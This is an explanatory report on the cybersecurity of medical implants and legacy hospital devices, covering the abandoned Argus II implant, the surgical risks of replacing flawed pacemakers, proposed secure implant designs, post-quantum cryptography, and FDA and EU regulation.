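The company behind the Argus II retinal implant stopped supporting it while people still had it implanted, although nobody has reported a security flaw in the device. The Argus II gave limited vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. It stimulated the retina through 60 electrodes, and users could make out simple shapes such as the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013, and more than 350 people received one.

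The US maker, Second Sight, had money problems for years. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that the company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020, and that some users became blind again. Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* adds that upgrades and repairs were no longer available. Ross Doerr, who has an Argus II, told Science Friday that the company had promised lifetime support, which he had learned meant "the life of the company making the promise".

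An Argus II implant that has stopped working may still cause medical complications or interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it can be painful and expensive. Patients therefore had to choose between keeping a useless device in the eye and having an operation that could not restore their sight.

Second Sight merged in 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing a weight-loss implant. The combined company, Vivani, moved the vision business into a subsidiary called Cortigent. MedTech Dive reports that Cortigent had seven employees and acknowledged that the earlier layoffs had made it harder to support users. According to Neurotech Reports, Cortigent had no operating revenue and lost $2.2 million in 2024, and its auditors doubted it could stay in business. Vivani has since agreed to combine Cortigent with ClearOne, a listed company that had already sold its operating business.

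If an AI search found a flaw in such an implant, there might be no engineers to write a patch. An Argus II user could at least stop using the external equipment. Someone who depends on a pacemaker could not switch it off, and their doctor might eventually have no working programmer for it. A maker could reduce this danger by depositing its firmware, design documents and programmer software with a third party while it still has money. But another company would need engineers, funding and a regulator's permission to use them.

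### Replacing an implant because of a flaw

Replacing a pacemaker or an ICD that has a security flaw nobody can fix requires surgery. Doctors know the risks of this surgery fairly well because they have often had to decide whether to replace implants after a maker announced a mechanical or electrical defect. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reviews the results.

| Operation | Result |
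|---|---|
| Replacing ICDs under a safety warning, 533 Canadian patients | 5.8% had major complications, and two patients died |
| Replacing ICDs under a safety warning, another study | 4.1% had major complications |
| Replacing only the generator, REPLACE study | 4.9% had major complications |
| Replacing the generator and adding a lead, REPLACE study | 12.7% had major complications |
| Planned pacemaker replacement, 8,380 Danish patients | 2.9% developed an infection |

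In the Canadian study, replacing the implants caused more complications than the defect that prompted the replacements. Both deaths followed surgery to remove infected leads. A security flaw is normally in the generator, so surgeons can usually leave the leads in place and avoid a riskier operation. Removing the whole system is much more dangerous, and few patients could safely do without it.

A second operation at the same site also carries more risk than the first. *Measures to Prevent Infection in Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device Replacements or Upgrades* cites studies in which complications around the implant that required another procedure were up to 2.2 times as likely. Many patients who have a device replaced are already ill. Of the 298 patients in *Infections after high-voltage cardiac implantable electronic device replacements*, 65% had heart failure.

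The break-even method used above for firmware updates also works here, with one change. A patient with a worn-out battery would need the operation anyway, so replacing the implant early brings surgery forward. Suppose a battery lasts ten years and has four left. Over a long life, throwing away those four years adds four tenths of an operation. If each operation has a 5% chance of a major complication, the patient accepts an extra 2% chance in return for four years without the flaw, or 0.5% for each year of protection. The remaining battery life cancels out, which leaves:

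*break-even chance of attack per year = chance of a major complication ÷ (battery life in years × severity of an attack)*

Severity here means how many times worse an attack is than a typical major complication. If an attack is 20 times worse, early replacement makes sense only when the patient's yearly chance of attack is above one in 4,000. For an older patient who would probably never need another battery, early replacement adds a whole operation, so with four years left the threshold is about one in 1,600 per year.

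Experience with Abbott's unpatched implants suggested an upper limit of about one attack per million patients per year, or one in 125,000 if doctors recognised only one attack in eight. Even the higher limit is about 30 times too low to justify surgery. The severity figure is a guess, but only a large error in it would change this conclusion.

The upper limit is based on past attacks, so it cannot rule out a sudden change. If someone began to harm patients with a particular model, doctors would have to redo the calculation that day, and surgeons could not replace 100,000 implants quickly. Replacing them all would also cause about 5,000 major complications, at a 5% rate. It would be better to limit the implant's radio functions, if the design allows it, and operate first on the patients in most danger. A patient with a known enemy could also ask doctors to limit the radio, as Dick Cheney did.

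For nearly everyone else, the best time to get rid of the flaw is the next planned battery replacement, provided the new model does not have it. The hospital or insurer would then pay for an operation the patient needed anyway.

### Handing the risk from maker to hospital

When a maker stops supporting a scanner or a pump, the hospital becomes responsible for protecting it, often without having planned to. Three documents from 2023 describe how makers and hospitals should arrange this handover. The IMDRF's guidance assigns duties to each side through the device's life and covers what a hospital should do after support ends. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a group of US makers, hospitals and government agencies, spent three years on a more detailed guide. MITRE, under contract to the FDA, then examined why hospitals found such advice hard to follow.

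Well before support ends, the maker tells customers the end date. It also supplies the software bill of materials (SBOM) and other security information the hospital will need. The hospital then decides whether it can keep the device safely. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* offers a Responsibility Transfer Framework for this decision, with questions about safety and effectiveness, effects on patient care, and technical risk. If the hospital keeps the device, it takes over watching for new flaws and protecting the device from attack.

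This is much easier for a large hospital than for a small one. A rural hospital may have nobody who can judge an SBOM, and if it retires an old scanner, it may have to go without one. MITRE also found that large hospitals sell the equipment they replace to smaller ones, sometimes through the makers, so the devices that are hardest to protect can end up in the hospitals least able to protect them. MITRE recommends that larger hospitals help smaller neighbours with advice and security services. US rules against improper payments between healthcare providers used to discourage such gifts, but regulators added an exception for cybersecurity in 2020.

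MITRE notes that the IMDRF's guidance excludes implants and devices for home use, although makers can apply some of its recommendations to them. The exclusion is understandable, because a patient cannot take over a maker's security work as a hospital can. But the main international guidance on old devices was therefore not written for people with a MiniMed pump, an Argus II or a pacemaker. MITRE proposed a study to define separate procedures for these patients.

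Faster discovery makes the handover harder to judge. A hospital that accepts an old pump with three known flaws may have thirty a year later, after somebody searches the firmware with AI. The hospital would be wise to assume that more flaws exist and to ask whether the pump would still be safe if an attacker could use any of them. If its safety depends on network segmentation, the hospital can budget for that from the start.

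### Who should pay for replacement?

On 1 April 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing on security flaws in legacy medical devices. The witnesses included Kevin Fu, Christian Dameff and Greg Garcia, who directs the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group. Another witness, Michelle Jump, headed MedSec, the firm that had given its findings on St. Jude's implants to a short seller in 2016. The government began large layoffs at its health agencies that day, and Democrats argued that losing FDA staff would make devices less safe.

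As of early December 2026, no US law appears to fund the replacement of legacy devices or require makers to support devices for a minimum number of years. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act generally requires at least five years of support for connected products, but it excludes medical devices because other EU rules cover them. Even if the Act applied, a scanner that a hospital keeps for fifteen years could go without support for the last ten.

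A longer minimum support period would give hospitals a date to plan around and encourage makers to choose components that will last. Makers can reasonably object that they depend on their own suppliers. A company that builds a scanner around Windows cannot write Microsoft's patches after Microsoft stops, and it may have to redesign and retest the scanner to move it to a newer version of Windows. The company would add the expected cost to the price, so hospitals would pay for the longer support in advance.

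Leasing would leave the maker or a finance company with the old equipment. MITRE reports that hospitals mostly prefer to buy, because leasing often costs more and gives them less control. Leasing companies have little incentive to upgrade the hardware, so a leased device can become outdated too.

A government task force suggested in 2017 that hospitals could trade in old devices for a subsidy, as American drivers did with cars under the "cash for clunkers" programme. The sums could be large, since a hospital that replaces a $1.5 million scanner after ten years instead of the planned fifteen loses a third of the scanner's working life, worth about $500,000. MITRE adds that a new device may require building work, network changes and staff training, which a subsidy based on the purchase price might not cover. Any scheme should require hospitals to scrap the old devices, or some would end up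 in smaller hospitals.

Arnett reports that one security executive sees a model in Germany, where a national programme required hospitals to write cybersecurity plans and gave them money to implement the plans. Garcia cautions that one-time payments cannot solve a problem that has built up over decades. AI strengthens this objection, because faster discovery of flaws could turn the subsidised devices into legacy devices early too.

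MITRE lists other ways to put pressure on hospitals, such as tying insurance premiums and government payments to how much outdated equipment they own. It also recommends first collecting reliable figures on that equipment, without using them to punish anyone. These ideas conflict, because a hospital that expects to lose money for each old device it reports has a reason to undercount. Collecting the figures first, with a promise of no penalties, would at least show how much a replacement programme would cost.

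Replacing only part of a device may be a cheaper long-term answer. MITRE wants research into modular designs that separate the general-purpose computer from the parts that treat or measure the patient. A hospital could then replace a scanner's outdated computer and keep the rest. The maker would still have to prove that the new part did not affect the old ones, and MITRE wants the research to find faster ways to do that.

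## Proposals for implants that are harder to attack

A patient who waits for the next battery replacement to get rid of a flaw gains little if the new implant is just as easy to attack. Researchers have been proposing more secure designs since 2008. Some designs control who can connect to an implant by radio, and others aim to reduce flaws in its software.

### Little power and no shared password

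An implant usually has to work for about ten years on one battery, according to *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* (2019). A pacemaker battery holds roughly 10,000 joules. Over ten years, that allows an average of about 30 microwatts for everything the pacemaker does, including pacing the heart. If its radio draws 15 milliwatts while active, an attacker who could keep the radio on would empty the battery in about eight days.

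Security calculations use an implant's battery power. A design that raised total consumption by 7% would shorten a ten-year battery life by about eight months. Implants also have small processors and little memory, so designers can't simply copy a phone's security software.

Emergencies make implants harder to secure, because an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital abroad where nobody has the implant's password, and a doctor may need to read or reprogram it within minutes. *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices* (Rostami, Burleson and colleagues, 2013) describes the tension between this need and the danger of malicious access.

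Security conflicts with emergency access because an implant can check a stranger only by what the stranger presents, such as a secret, an object or evidence that they are nearby. An emergency doctor has no secret arranged in advance, so any rule that admits every such doctor will also admit an attacker who can meet the same requirements. Designers can make those requirements harder for an attacker to meet, but they can't exclude every attacker without sometimes excluding a doctor.

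| What opens the implant | What an emergency doctor does | How an attacker could get in |
|---|---|---|
| A key shared by all approved programmers | Uses any approved programmer | Steals a programmer or extracts its key |
| A key on a bracelet or tattooed on the skin | Reads it off the patient | Photographs it |
| Removal of a worn shield | Takes it off | Takes it off, or waits until the patient forgets it |
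| A matching heartbeat reading | Holds a reader against the patient for about 15 seconds | Touches the patient, or measures the heartbeat from a distance |
| Closeness to the implant | Holds a reader within a few inches | Gets as close, or fakes the distance |

Many researchers accept touching the patient as sufficient proof that someone may access an implant, because anyone who can touch an unconscious patient has easier ways to hurt them than reprogramming a pacemaker.

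The conflict between security and emergency access is narrower in practice than much of the research suggests. Without a radio or password, doctors can hold a magnet over most ICDs to stop them from giving shocks, or over most pacemakers to make them pace at a fixed rate. They can therefore stop unnecessary shocks at once, but they still need the radio to read the implant's records or change its settings.

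### Power taken from the reader's signal

Halperin and colleagues, who took control of an ICD in 2008, also built defences that drew no power from the implant's battery. Their prototype was a small chip that ran on energy from the reader's radio signal, as a contactless bank card does. The implant would turn on its main radio only after the chip had approved the reader, so false requests could not drain the battery.

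The chip could sound an alarm when someone tried to connect, which would at least warn the patient. It could also require a login. The chip would send its serial number and a fresh random number to the programmer, which would combine the serial number with a master key to calculate the implant's own key, then encrypt the random number with it. The chip would do the same calculation and compare the answers. Any approved programmer could then access any implant, which is convenient in an emergency. But someone who extracted the master key from one programmer could also access every implant, and AI can speed up the search for such a key in a programmer's firmware.

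A third version needed no master key, and the chip sent a new key as sound that a microphone on the patient's skin could pick up. The researchers tested the chip under a centimetre of bacon, with ground beef underneath to imitate the body. Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013), in *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)*, note that sending a 128-bit key took only 400 milliseconds, but that the part that made the sound had to be about a centimetre below the skin, which is too shallow for some implants.

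Other researchers soon showed that the sound also travelled far enough for them to pick up the key from five or six feet away, as Siddiqi, Beurskens and colleagues (2021) report in *Securing Implantable Medical Devices Using Ultrasound Waves*. This attack affects only the acoustic key, so running the login on the reader's energy remains a good way to protect the battery. The implant does need extra parts to collect, regulate and store that energy.

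### A shield outside the body

New implant designs do not help people who already have an implant. Denning, Fu and Kohno (2008) proposed a "cloaker", a device worn like a medical alert bracelet that would protect the implant while the patient wore it. Emergency staff could remove it and connect to the implant normally.

Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011), in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, built a working shield that protects an implant without changing it. A patient could wear the shield as a necklace. It passes messages between the implant and approved equipment over an encrypted link, and blocks everyone else by *jamming*, or sending radio noise on the same frequency. Keeping security outside the body also keeps the implant's own software simple. They note that software failures caused more than 11% of medical device recalls between 1999 and 2005.

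The difficult part is hearing the implant through the shield's own noise. The shield has two antennas side by side. One sends a random jamming signal *j*, and the other receives while also sending an "antidote" signal *x*. If *a* is the strength with which the jamming reaches the receiving antenna, and *b* the strength with which the antidote does, the two cancel when:

*x = −(a ÷ b) × j*

In tests, the antidote weakened the jamming at the shield's own receiver by 32 decibels, or a factor of about 1,600. The shield jammed at 100 times the strength of the implant's signal, so the noise left at that receiver was about a sixteenth as strong as the signal. Other receivers got the full noise. An eavesdropper 20 centimetres away got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing, while the shield lost 0.2% of the messages.

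The researchers also attacked a Medtronic ICD and a Medtronic CRT-D with commands recorded from a programmer they had bought on an auction website. The commands worked from up to 14 metres away without the shield, but failed even from 20 centimetres with it. A transmitter 100 times as powerful as the shield reached the implants from 27 metres without the shield, and from less than 5 metres in direct line of sight with it. The shield sounded an alarm every time such an attack succeeded.

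The shield could not stop the powerful transmitter, which exceeded the legal power limit that the shield obeyed. Jamming may be illegal in some places, and Gollakota and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use the design to consult a lawyer. The shield doesn't drain the implant's battery, but it has to be charged. The researchers estimate that a charge would last a day or more even with continuous jamming.

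Gollakota and colleagues argued that an eavesdropper with several antennas could not separate the implant's signal from the shield's jamming signal, because the two devices are so close together. In 2013 Nils Tippenhauer and colleagues tested that argument, including in a medical implant setting, and recovered data that jamming was supposed to hide. Their attack threatens the patient's privacy more than the treatment, because reading the implant's messages does not by itself let an attacker get a command past the shield.

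### Keys taken from the heartbeat

Rostami and colleagues proposed using the patient's heartbeat as a password. The time between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, and any equipment touching the patient can measure it. A doctor would hold a reader against the patient while the reader and the implant each measured the heartbeat, and the implant would grant access if the two measurements matched. Some existing implants could get this protection through a firmware update.

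H2H, as they call their system, stores each interval as an eight-bit number and uses only the last four bits, which vary most randomly. Two honest devices sometimes disagree about a bit. The error rate was 0.9% for the coarsest of the four and 8% for the finest, whereas someone guessing would be wrong half the time. The implant therefore compares how likely the observed errors are under each explanation:

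*accept if (chance of these errors when touching the patient) ÷ (chance of these errors when guessing) is above a set threshold*

The system penalizes an error in the coarsest bit about nine times as heavily as one in the finest bit, because a genuine reader rarely gets the coarsest bit wrong. With 15 heartbeats, which take 11 to 15 seconds, it should wrongly reject a genuine reader once in 10,000 attempts and accept a guess about once in 370 million.

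An attacker might try to pass a real doctor's reading on to the implant. To prevent this, the implant and the programmer first set up an encrypted channel and exchange sealed versions of their readings, each tied to that channel. Neither device can change its reading after sealing it, and a reading sealed for one channel is useless on another. The implant then reveals its reading, the programmer checks it before revealing its own, and the implant makes the final decision.

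The most demanding calculation drew 20 milliwatts. Even if it lasted a full second, it would use 0.02 joules, or 1/500,000 of the energy in a pacemaker battery. Keeping a 15-milliwatt radio on for the 15 seconds of measurement would use about ten times as much. The cryptography therefore uses little energy, but an attacker could still waste power by starting one session after another, unless something like Halperin's chip controlled access to the radio.

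Rostami and colleagues had no readings from real implants and used recordings from electrodes on the skin, so their error rates may not hold inside the body. Pacemaker-dependent patients could be a particular problem, since a pacemaker that sets every beat at a fixed rate leaves hardly any random variation to measure. *Enhancing heart-beat-based security for mHealth applications* (Seepers, Strydis and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to get keys up to 3.4 times as strong from people whose heart rate varies little. The method took about 45 seconds longer, which is a long time in an emergency.

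When the heart signal goes flat, H2H gives any programmer access to the implant. This is the right choice for the patient, because the medical danger is then far greater than the risk of attack. But an attacker who could make the implant register a flat signal would also gain access.

Cameras are a more obvious threat, because the skin changes colour very slightly with each beat. *Electrical Heart Signals can be Monitored from the Moon* (2015) examined how heart timings taken from video of a face would affect such keys. Rostami and colleagues had filmed four people from half a metre away and got the four bits wrong about half the time. Seepers largely settles the question in *Attacks on Heartbeat-Based Security Using Remote Photoplethysmography*, which found that a camera can match an optical pulse sensor on the skin, so keys from optical sensors are unsafe. The camera could not reproduce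 keys taken from the heart's electrical signal, which H2H uses.

The more serious objections concern the design itself. In *On the difficulty of using patient's physiological signals in cryptographic protocols* (2019), Marin, Argones Rúa and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the design and implementation of H2H and an older system, Biosec. Rostami and colleagues had already published an erratum to their H2H paper. Marin and colleagues still think heartbeat keys can work, but they recommend *fuzzy extractors*, which turn two slightly different readings into the same key. Rostami and colleagues had rejected these because they waste some of the scarce randomness.

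H2H was supposed to replace two heartbeat systems that researchers had already broken, but six years later Marin and colleagues published an attack on it. If a maker had put H2H into a pacemaker with a ten-year life in 2013, patients would have been left with implants that had a known weakness and several years of battery remaining. AI will probably shorten the time it takes to find such attacks, but makers could also use it to attack a design before they build it.

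### Measured distance and direct touch

Kasper Rasmussen and colleagues proposed in *Proximity-based Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2009) that an implant should measure how far away the reader is. The implant sends a message by radio, which arrives almost instantly, and the reader answers with ultrasound. Sound covers about 34 centimetres per millisecond in air, so the implant can calculate the distance:

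*distance = speed of sound × time until the answer arrives*

Discover Magazine's *Ultrasound Security Could Help Prevent Implanted Medical Devices From Getting Hacked* describes a system that uses the travel time of ultrasound to measure the distance between an implant and an external reader. An attacker across the room cannot appear closer by making sound travel faster. The system let an authenticated reader connect from up to about ten feet away and, in an emergency, let any reader connect from within a few inches. It measured distance accurately in tests in an artificial patient.

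Siddiqi and colleagues argue that the implant would still need protection against attacks that drain its battery, because the sound receiver contains an amplifier and other parts that need power. It also needs shielding from radio interference, because the method is safe only if the answer arrives as sound. Rostami and colleagues add that researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in systems that measure distance.

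*Access control for implantable medical devices* proposes combining a login with a proximity check that compares heart signals from inside and outside the body. The method was 92.92% accurate on day-long recordings from 199 people. About one decision in 14 was therefore wrong, which is too many for a system that might keep a doctor out.

SecureEcho, a design by Siddiqi and colleagues, relies on direct contact instead of measured distance. A doctor presses an ultrasound probe against the skin above the implant. The ultrasound has a frequency of millions of cycles per second, and air absorbs it almost completely. The signal wakes the implant, whose receiver uses no power while waiting. The implant then sends a new secret key back through the body, and both sides use the key to encrypt their radio messages. Siddiqi and colleagues conclude that an attacker could not listen in or insert messages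 even from a few millimetres away.

This seems the most promising access design, because it protects both the battery and the key and gives an emergency doctor a simple action to perform. However, it needs an ultrasound part in every new implant, so it cannot help patients who already have implants. Also, if a later radio message fails its security check, the implant turns its radio off until someone repeats the pairing by touch. A nearby attacker could therefore stop the home monitor from receiving data, but could not drain the battery or change the treatment. Allowing a few failed messages before the radio turns off would reduce this problem but use slightly more power.

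### Leaving fewer flaws to find

Even good access control depends on software, and a mistake in the code that checks a login can let an attacker past it. Makers can remove whole classes of mistakes or make the remaining ones harder to find. AI weakens the second approach, because unpublished code and unusual processors mostly make an attack take more time and skill, and AI reduces the need for both.

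Separating therapy from communication can eliminate a class of vulnerabilities. SecureEcho uses one processor for treatment and another for radio messages and security, so an attacker who floods the implant with requests keeps only the second one busy. If the hardware also prevents the radio processor from writing to the therapy processor's memory, a mistake in the radio software cannot directly change how the heart is paced.

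The radio processor and the therapy processor can never be completely separated, because doctors have to change settings by radio. The therapy processor should therefore accept only a short list of commands and check each one against safe limits. An attacker who controlled the radio processor could still send a permitted but harmful setting. To prevent that, the therapy processor would have to itself verify that the command came from an approved programmer.

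*Memory-safe languages* prevent another class of security flaw. In C, the language of much embedded software, a programming mistake can let a program read or write beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers often use such errors to take control. Rust and similar languages prevent nearly all of them, either by blocking compilation or by stopping the program when the error occurs. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in such languages.

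Implants would probably gain less than phones from being programmed in Rust. The H2H prototype followed MISRA-C, a set of rules for critical software that forbids programs from requesting extra memory while running, which already prevents some of the errors that Rust does. It is also dangerous for a pacemaker's program to stop, so the designers would need to decide what the device does if that happens. Rust would not have fixed the flaw in Conexus, Medtronic's radio system, because the design did not include a check on who was sending commands.

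*Mathematical proof* is the most rigorous proposal. Engineers write an exact specification of what the software should do and then prove, with a computer checking every step, that the code always does it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools. DARPA later had professional attackers try to break into an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They started with control of one part of its computer but could not reach the flight controls.

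If someone has correctly proved that a device's software has a property, even a very capable AI cannot find a violation of that property, though it can still find what the specification left out or a fault in the processor that the proof assumed would work. A proof that Conexus matched its specification would not have helped if the specification did not require a login. The industry has known of the idea since at least 2007, when Boston Scientific gave researchers a detailed pacemaker specification as a challenge for such methods. Cost was the main obstacle, but it is falling because AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check. The small program that checks logins and limits commands would be a sensible place to start.

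*Signed firmware* prevents attackers from installing their own firmware on an implant. The maker digitally signs each release with a secret key, and the implant installs a release only if its signature is valid. The implant also has to refuse old releases, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. Signature checks would have fixed the flaw that researchers found in a Biotronik pacemaker. They don't protect against mistakes in the maker's own firmware, because that firmware has a valid signature.

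A *safe fallback mode* limits the harm that flaws can do to a patient, though it doesn't remove them. If the main software fails, a simple separate circuit keeps pacing the heart. Choosing what triggers the fallback is difficult. It should take over only when the treatment software itself has stopped working. A suspected attack is a poor trigger, as the two shocks from Abbott's older ICD firmware suggest, and turning off the radio without changing the treatment is a safer response.

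### Cryptography that can be replaced

Even correct software can become unsafe if someone breaks the cryptography it uses. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, which H2H uses, and the other common methods for agreeing on keys and signing firmware. No such computer exists yet, but NIST's 2024 draft transition plan would disallow these methods after 2035, within the life of some pacemakers implanted today.

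In August 2024 NIST published standards for replacements, known as *post-quantum* methods. They require an implant to send or receive much more data.

| Method | Purpose | Data sent | Expected to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Agreeing on a key | 64 bytes | No |
| ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing on a key | 2,272 bytes | Yes |
| Ed25519 | Signing | 64 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signing | 2,420 bytes | Yes |
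| SLH-DSA-128s | Signing | 7,856 bytes | Yes |

Each side's part in an ML-KEM key agreement takes less than a million steps on a processor similar to the one in the H2H prototype, compared with about five million for the prototype's RSA encryption. ML-KEM's longer messages keep the radio on for longer, but an implant needs to agree on a key only when it pairs with new equipment. After that, it can use AES, a secret-key method that quantum computers threaten much less. SecureEcho would avoid most of the extra computation and radio time because it sends the key through the body and needs neither RSA nor ML-KEM.

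A post-quantum method chosen today may need to be replaced within ten years. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on such problems that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems far faster than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

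A pacemaker manufacturer has to decide now which cryptography will still be safe in the mid-2030s, whereas a website operator can keep following the news. Experts' best guess about what will be safe changed within a week, so it is sensible to make an implant's cryptography replaceable without surgery.

An implant needs a way to replace its signature method safely even after that method has been broken. If it checks new firmware only with ML-DSA and someone breaks ML-DSA, an attacker can forge the update meant to fix the problem. The designer could require two signatures on every release, such as ML-DSA, which depends on lattices, and SLH-DSA, which does not, so that an attacker would have to break both. The larger signature adds less than a second to an update at 100,000 bits per second, a delay that hardly matters when updates happen a few times in ten years.

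The implant also needs spare memory for a larger cryptographic method, and it must stop accepting the old method once the new one is installed. Circuits built to speed up one method save power but cannot be changed later, so they suit AES better than the newer methods. Replacing a method still requires a firmware update, which carries the same small risk of surgery as Abbott's updates did.

### What has reached patients

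As of early December 2026, no company appears to sell the shield or an implant with H2H, ultrasonic distance measurement or SecureEcho. Makers have adopted simpler versions of some of these ideas. The short-range equipment that opens a clinic session crudely limits access by distance, and backup modes are common. Newer pacemakers that connect to phones encrypt their data. Makers publish too little about their firmware for outsiders to tell how many implants check signatures or use memory-safe code.

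Part of the reason is the lack of known attacks. R&D World suggested that companies' willingness to pay for the shield, and patients' willingness to carry it, would depend on how serious they thought the threat was. Makers also have reason to fear blame, as doctors do when deciding on an update, because everyone would notice if a lock kept out an emergency doctor.

Emergency access also requires competing manufacturers to cooperate. A heartbeat or ultrasound reader is useful only if the hospital where the patient arrives has one that works with that brand of implant and staff who know how to use it. A manufacturer acting alone could supply its own clinics but not every emergency department. An industry standard for a common emergency reader would solve this, although a flaw in the standard would then affect every brand.

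The software measures need no such agreement, because a maker can separate the processors, sign its firmware and prove the login code correct without changing anything for doctors or patients. These measures are easiest to include at the start of a new design, and a pacemaker takes years to develop, so most patients would get them only with a later replacement.

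## What the law requires of new devices, and how it is enforced

Regulators try to check a device's security before it goes on sale. In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws since March 2023. The European Union relies on broader safety rules, and Britain relies on older ones. These rules apply mainly to new products, but most implants now in use have older designs.

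### Which devices Section 524B covers

Congress passed Section 524B in December 2022. The law, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

The FDA reads the internet condition broadly. Its February guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), counts any device with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a USB port or the magnetic link that a clinic's programmer uses to reach an implant at close range. The agency reasons that if a device is able to connect to the internet, someone may connect it, whatever the maker intended. On this reading, the law covers practically every new pacemaker, ICD and networked pump. A narrower reading would exclude many implants, because a pacemaker exchanges data only with equipment near the patient.

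A maker could challenge that reading in court. The guidance is not legally binding, and since 2024 US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. A pacemaker with only a magnetic link would make the best test case. But few makers would delay a product for years to avoid writing a security plan, and the FDA could still ask about security under its general duty to keep unsafe devices off the market.

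### What an application has to contain

The law itself is short. Most of the detail comes from the FDA's advice.

| Subject | What the law requires | What the FDA advises |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Nothing specific | An analysis of possible attacks on the device and everything it connects to |
| SBOM | A list for the FDA that includes commercial and open-source components | A machine-readable list for customers too, and for the FDA the date when support for each component ends |
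| Security testing | No named tests, but processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security | Tests with malformed data, searches for built-in passwords and attempted break-ins |
| Disclosure plan | A plan to find and address flaws "in a reasonable time", including coordinated disclosure | Named staff, a list of sources to watch and a way to tell customers |
| Update plan | Patches on a regular cycle, and sooner for critical flaws | A description of the whole route from the maker's server to the device, and records of how long patches take |

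A *threat model* sets out how someone might attack a device and what would stop them. The FDA tells makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or repeat messages. An infusion pump should therefore not trust a new drug table just because it came from inside the hospital. The FDA also wants makers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together and the ward has too few nurses to watch every patient. CVSS 3.0 severity scores would not reflect this danger.

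The FDA thinks nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so it asks device makers to judge how easily someone could exploit each flaw, and to assume the worst if they cannot justify a milder judgment. Unlike a doctor deciding whether to update an implant, a designer can remove a flaw without putting a patient through a procedure.

The law requires makers to give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a device's software, but it doesn't require them to give the list to hospitals. The FDA only recommends that they do. It also asks makers to list the known flaws in each component, explain how they found those flaws, and plan for replacing components whose suppliers stop supporting them.

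The FDA advises makers to test whether an attacker could combine several small flaws. It also advises them to hire or assign people to try to break into the device, then report how independent those testers were, how long they had and what they found. After the device goes on sale, the FDA suggests repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as every year.

The update plan should cover the whole route a patch takes, including equipment that the maker does not control. The FDA gives the example of the route from a maker's server to the programmer in a heart clinic. Rios and Butts found their flaw on this kind of route when they examined Medtronic's programmers.

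The FDA also recommends that makers record what percentage of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took to prepare and how long it took to reach devices in use. Abbott is unusual in having published a record of its implant updates. If the FDA required these figures and published them, hospitals could compare makers before buying.

### When the FDA can refuse

The law lets the FDA decide what information an application must include, so its guidance carries weight even though it is nonbinding. A maker that leaves out a threat model has to convince reviewers in some other way. But *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by lawyers, notes that the guidance does not mandate particular technical measures. A maker may choose its own form of encryption or login, as long as it can defend the choice.

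Since October 2023, makers have had to file nearly all 510(k) applications on an electronic form. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts an application on hold at an early check if the security section lacks accurate answers or the right attachments. This check catches missing documents but cannot show whether the device is secure.

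Reviewers judge the security itself later. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. In that case, the agency may ask for more evidence and would probably refuse clearance if that evidence is inadequate. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes in *From Vulnerability to Violation* that the FDA can now reject a device over security alone, and warns makers that matching the protections of a similar device already on sale may not be enough.

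A maker also breaks the law if, after approval, it fails to maintain its security processes or supply the required patches, and the government can take it to court. Phrases such as "reasonably justified" leave plenty of room to argue about when a patch is late.

Applications submitted before 29 March 2023 are exempt from Section 524B. If a maker changes an older device in a way that needs FDA review, the new application has to meet the section's requirements. Even for a new material or sterilisation method, the maker has to supply a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a plan for handling flaws, and the FDA wants to know about any critical flaws. For a change to encryption or login, the FDA expects the full set of security documents.

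This could discourage some of the most useful repairs. Suppose Medtronic wanted to add a check on commands to an ICD it designed in 2015. The change would probably need FDA approval, and the company would have to document the security of the whole design, including parts it could not update. Morgan Lewis points out that the law has no exception for legacy devices and that the FDA did not promise leniency in its 2025 guidance. The FDA can exempt types of device, and it could use that power narrowly, for changes that only improve the security of products already in use.

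### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to follow the state of the art when developing software, including in information security, and to protect devices against unauthorised access. They also have to state what protection the hospital's network must provide. The regulation does not require a software bill of materials (SBOM) or set a timetable for patches. An EU advisory group published more detailed security guidance in December 2019, but it is not binding. For pacemakers and other high-risk devices, an independent certifier called a *notified body* checks the maker's evidence, so security reviews depend on the expertise of many organisations instead of one agency.

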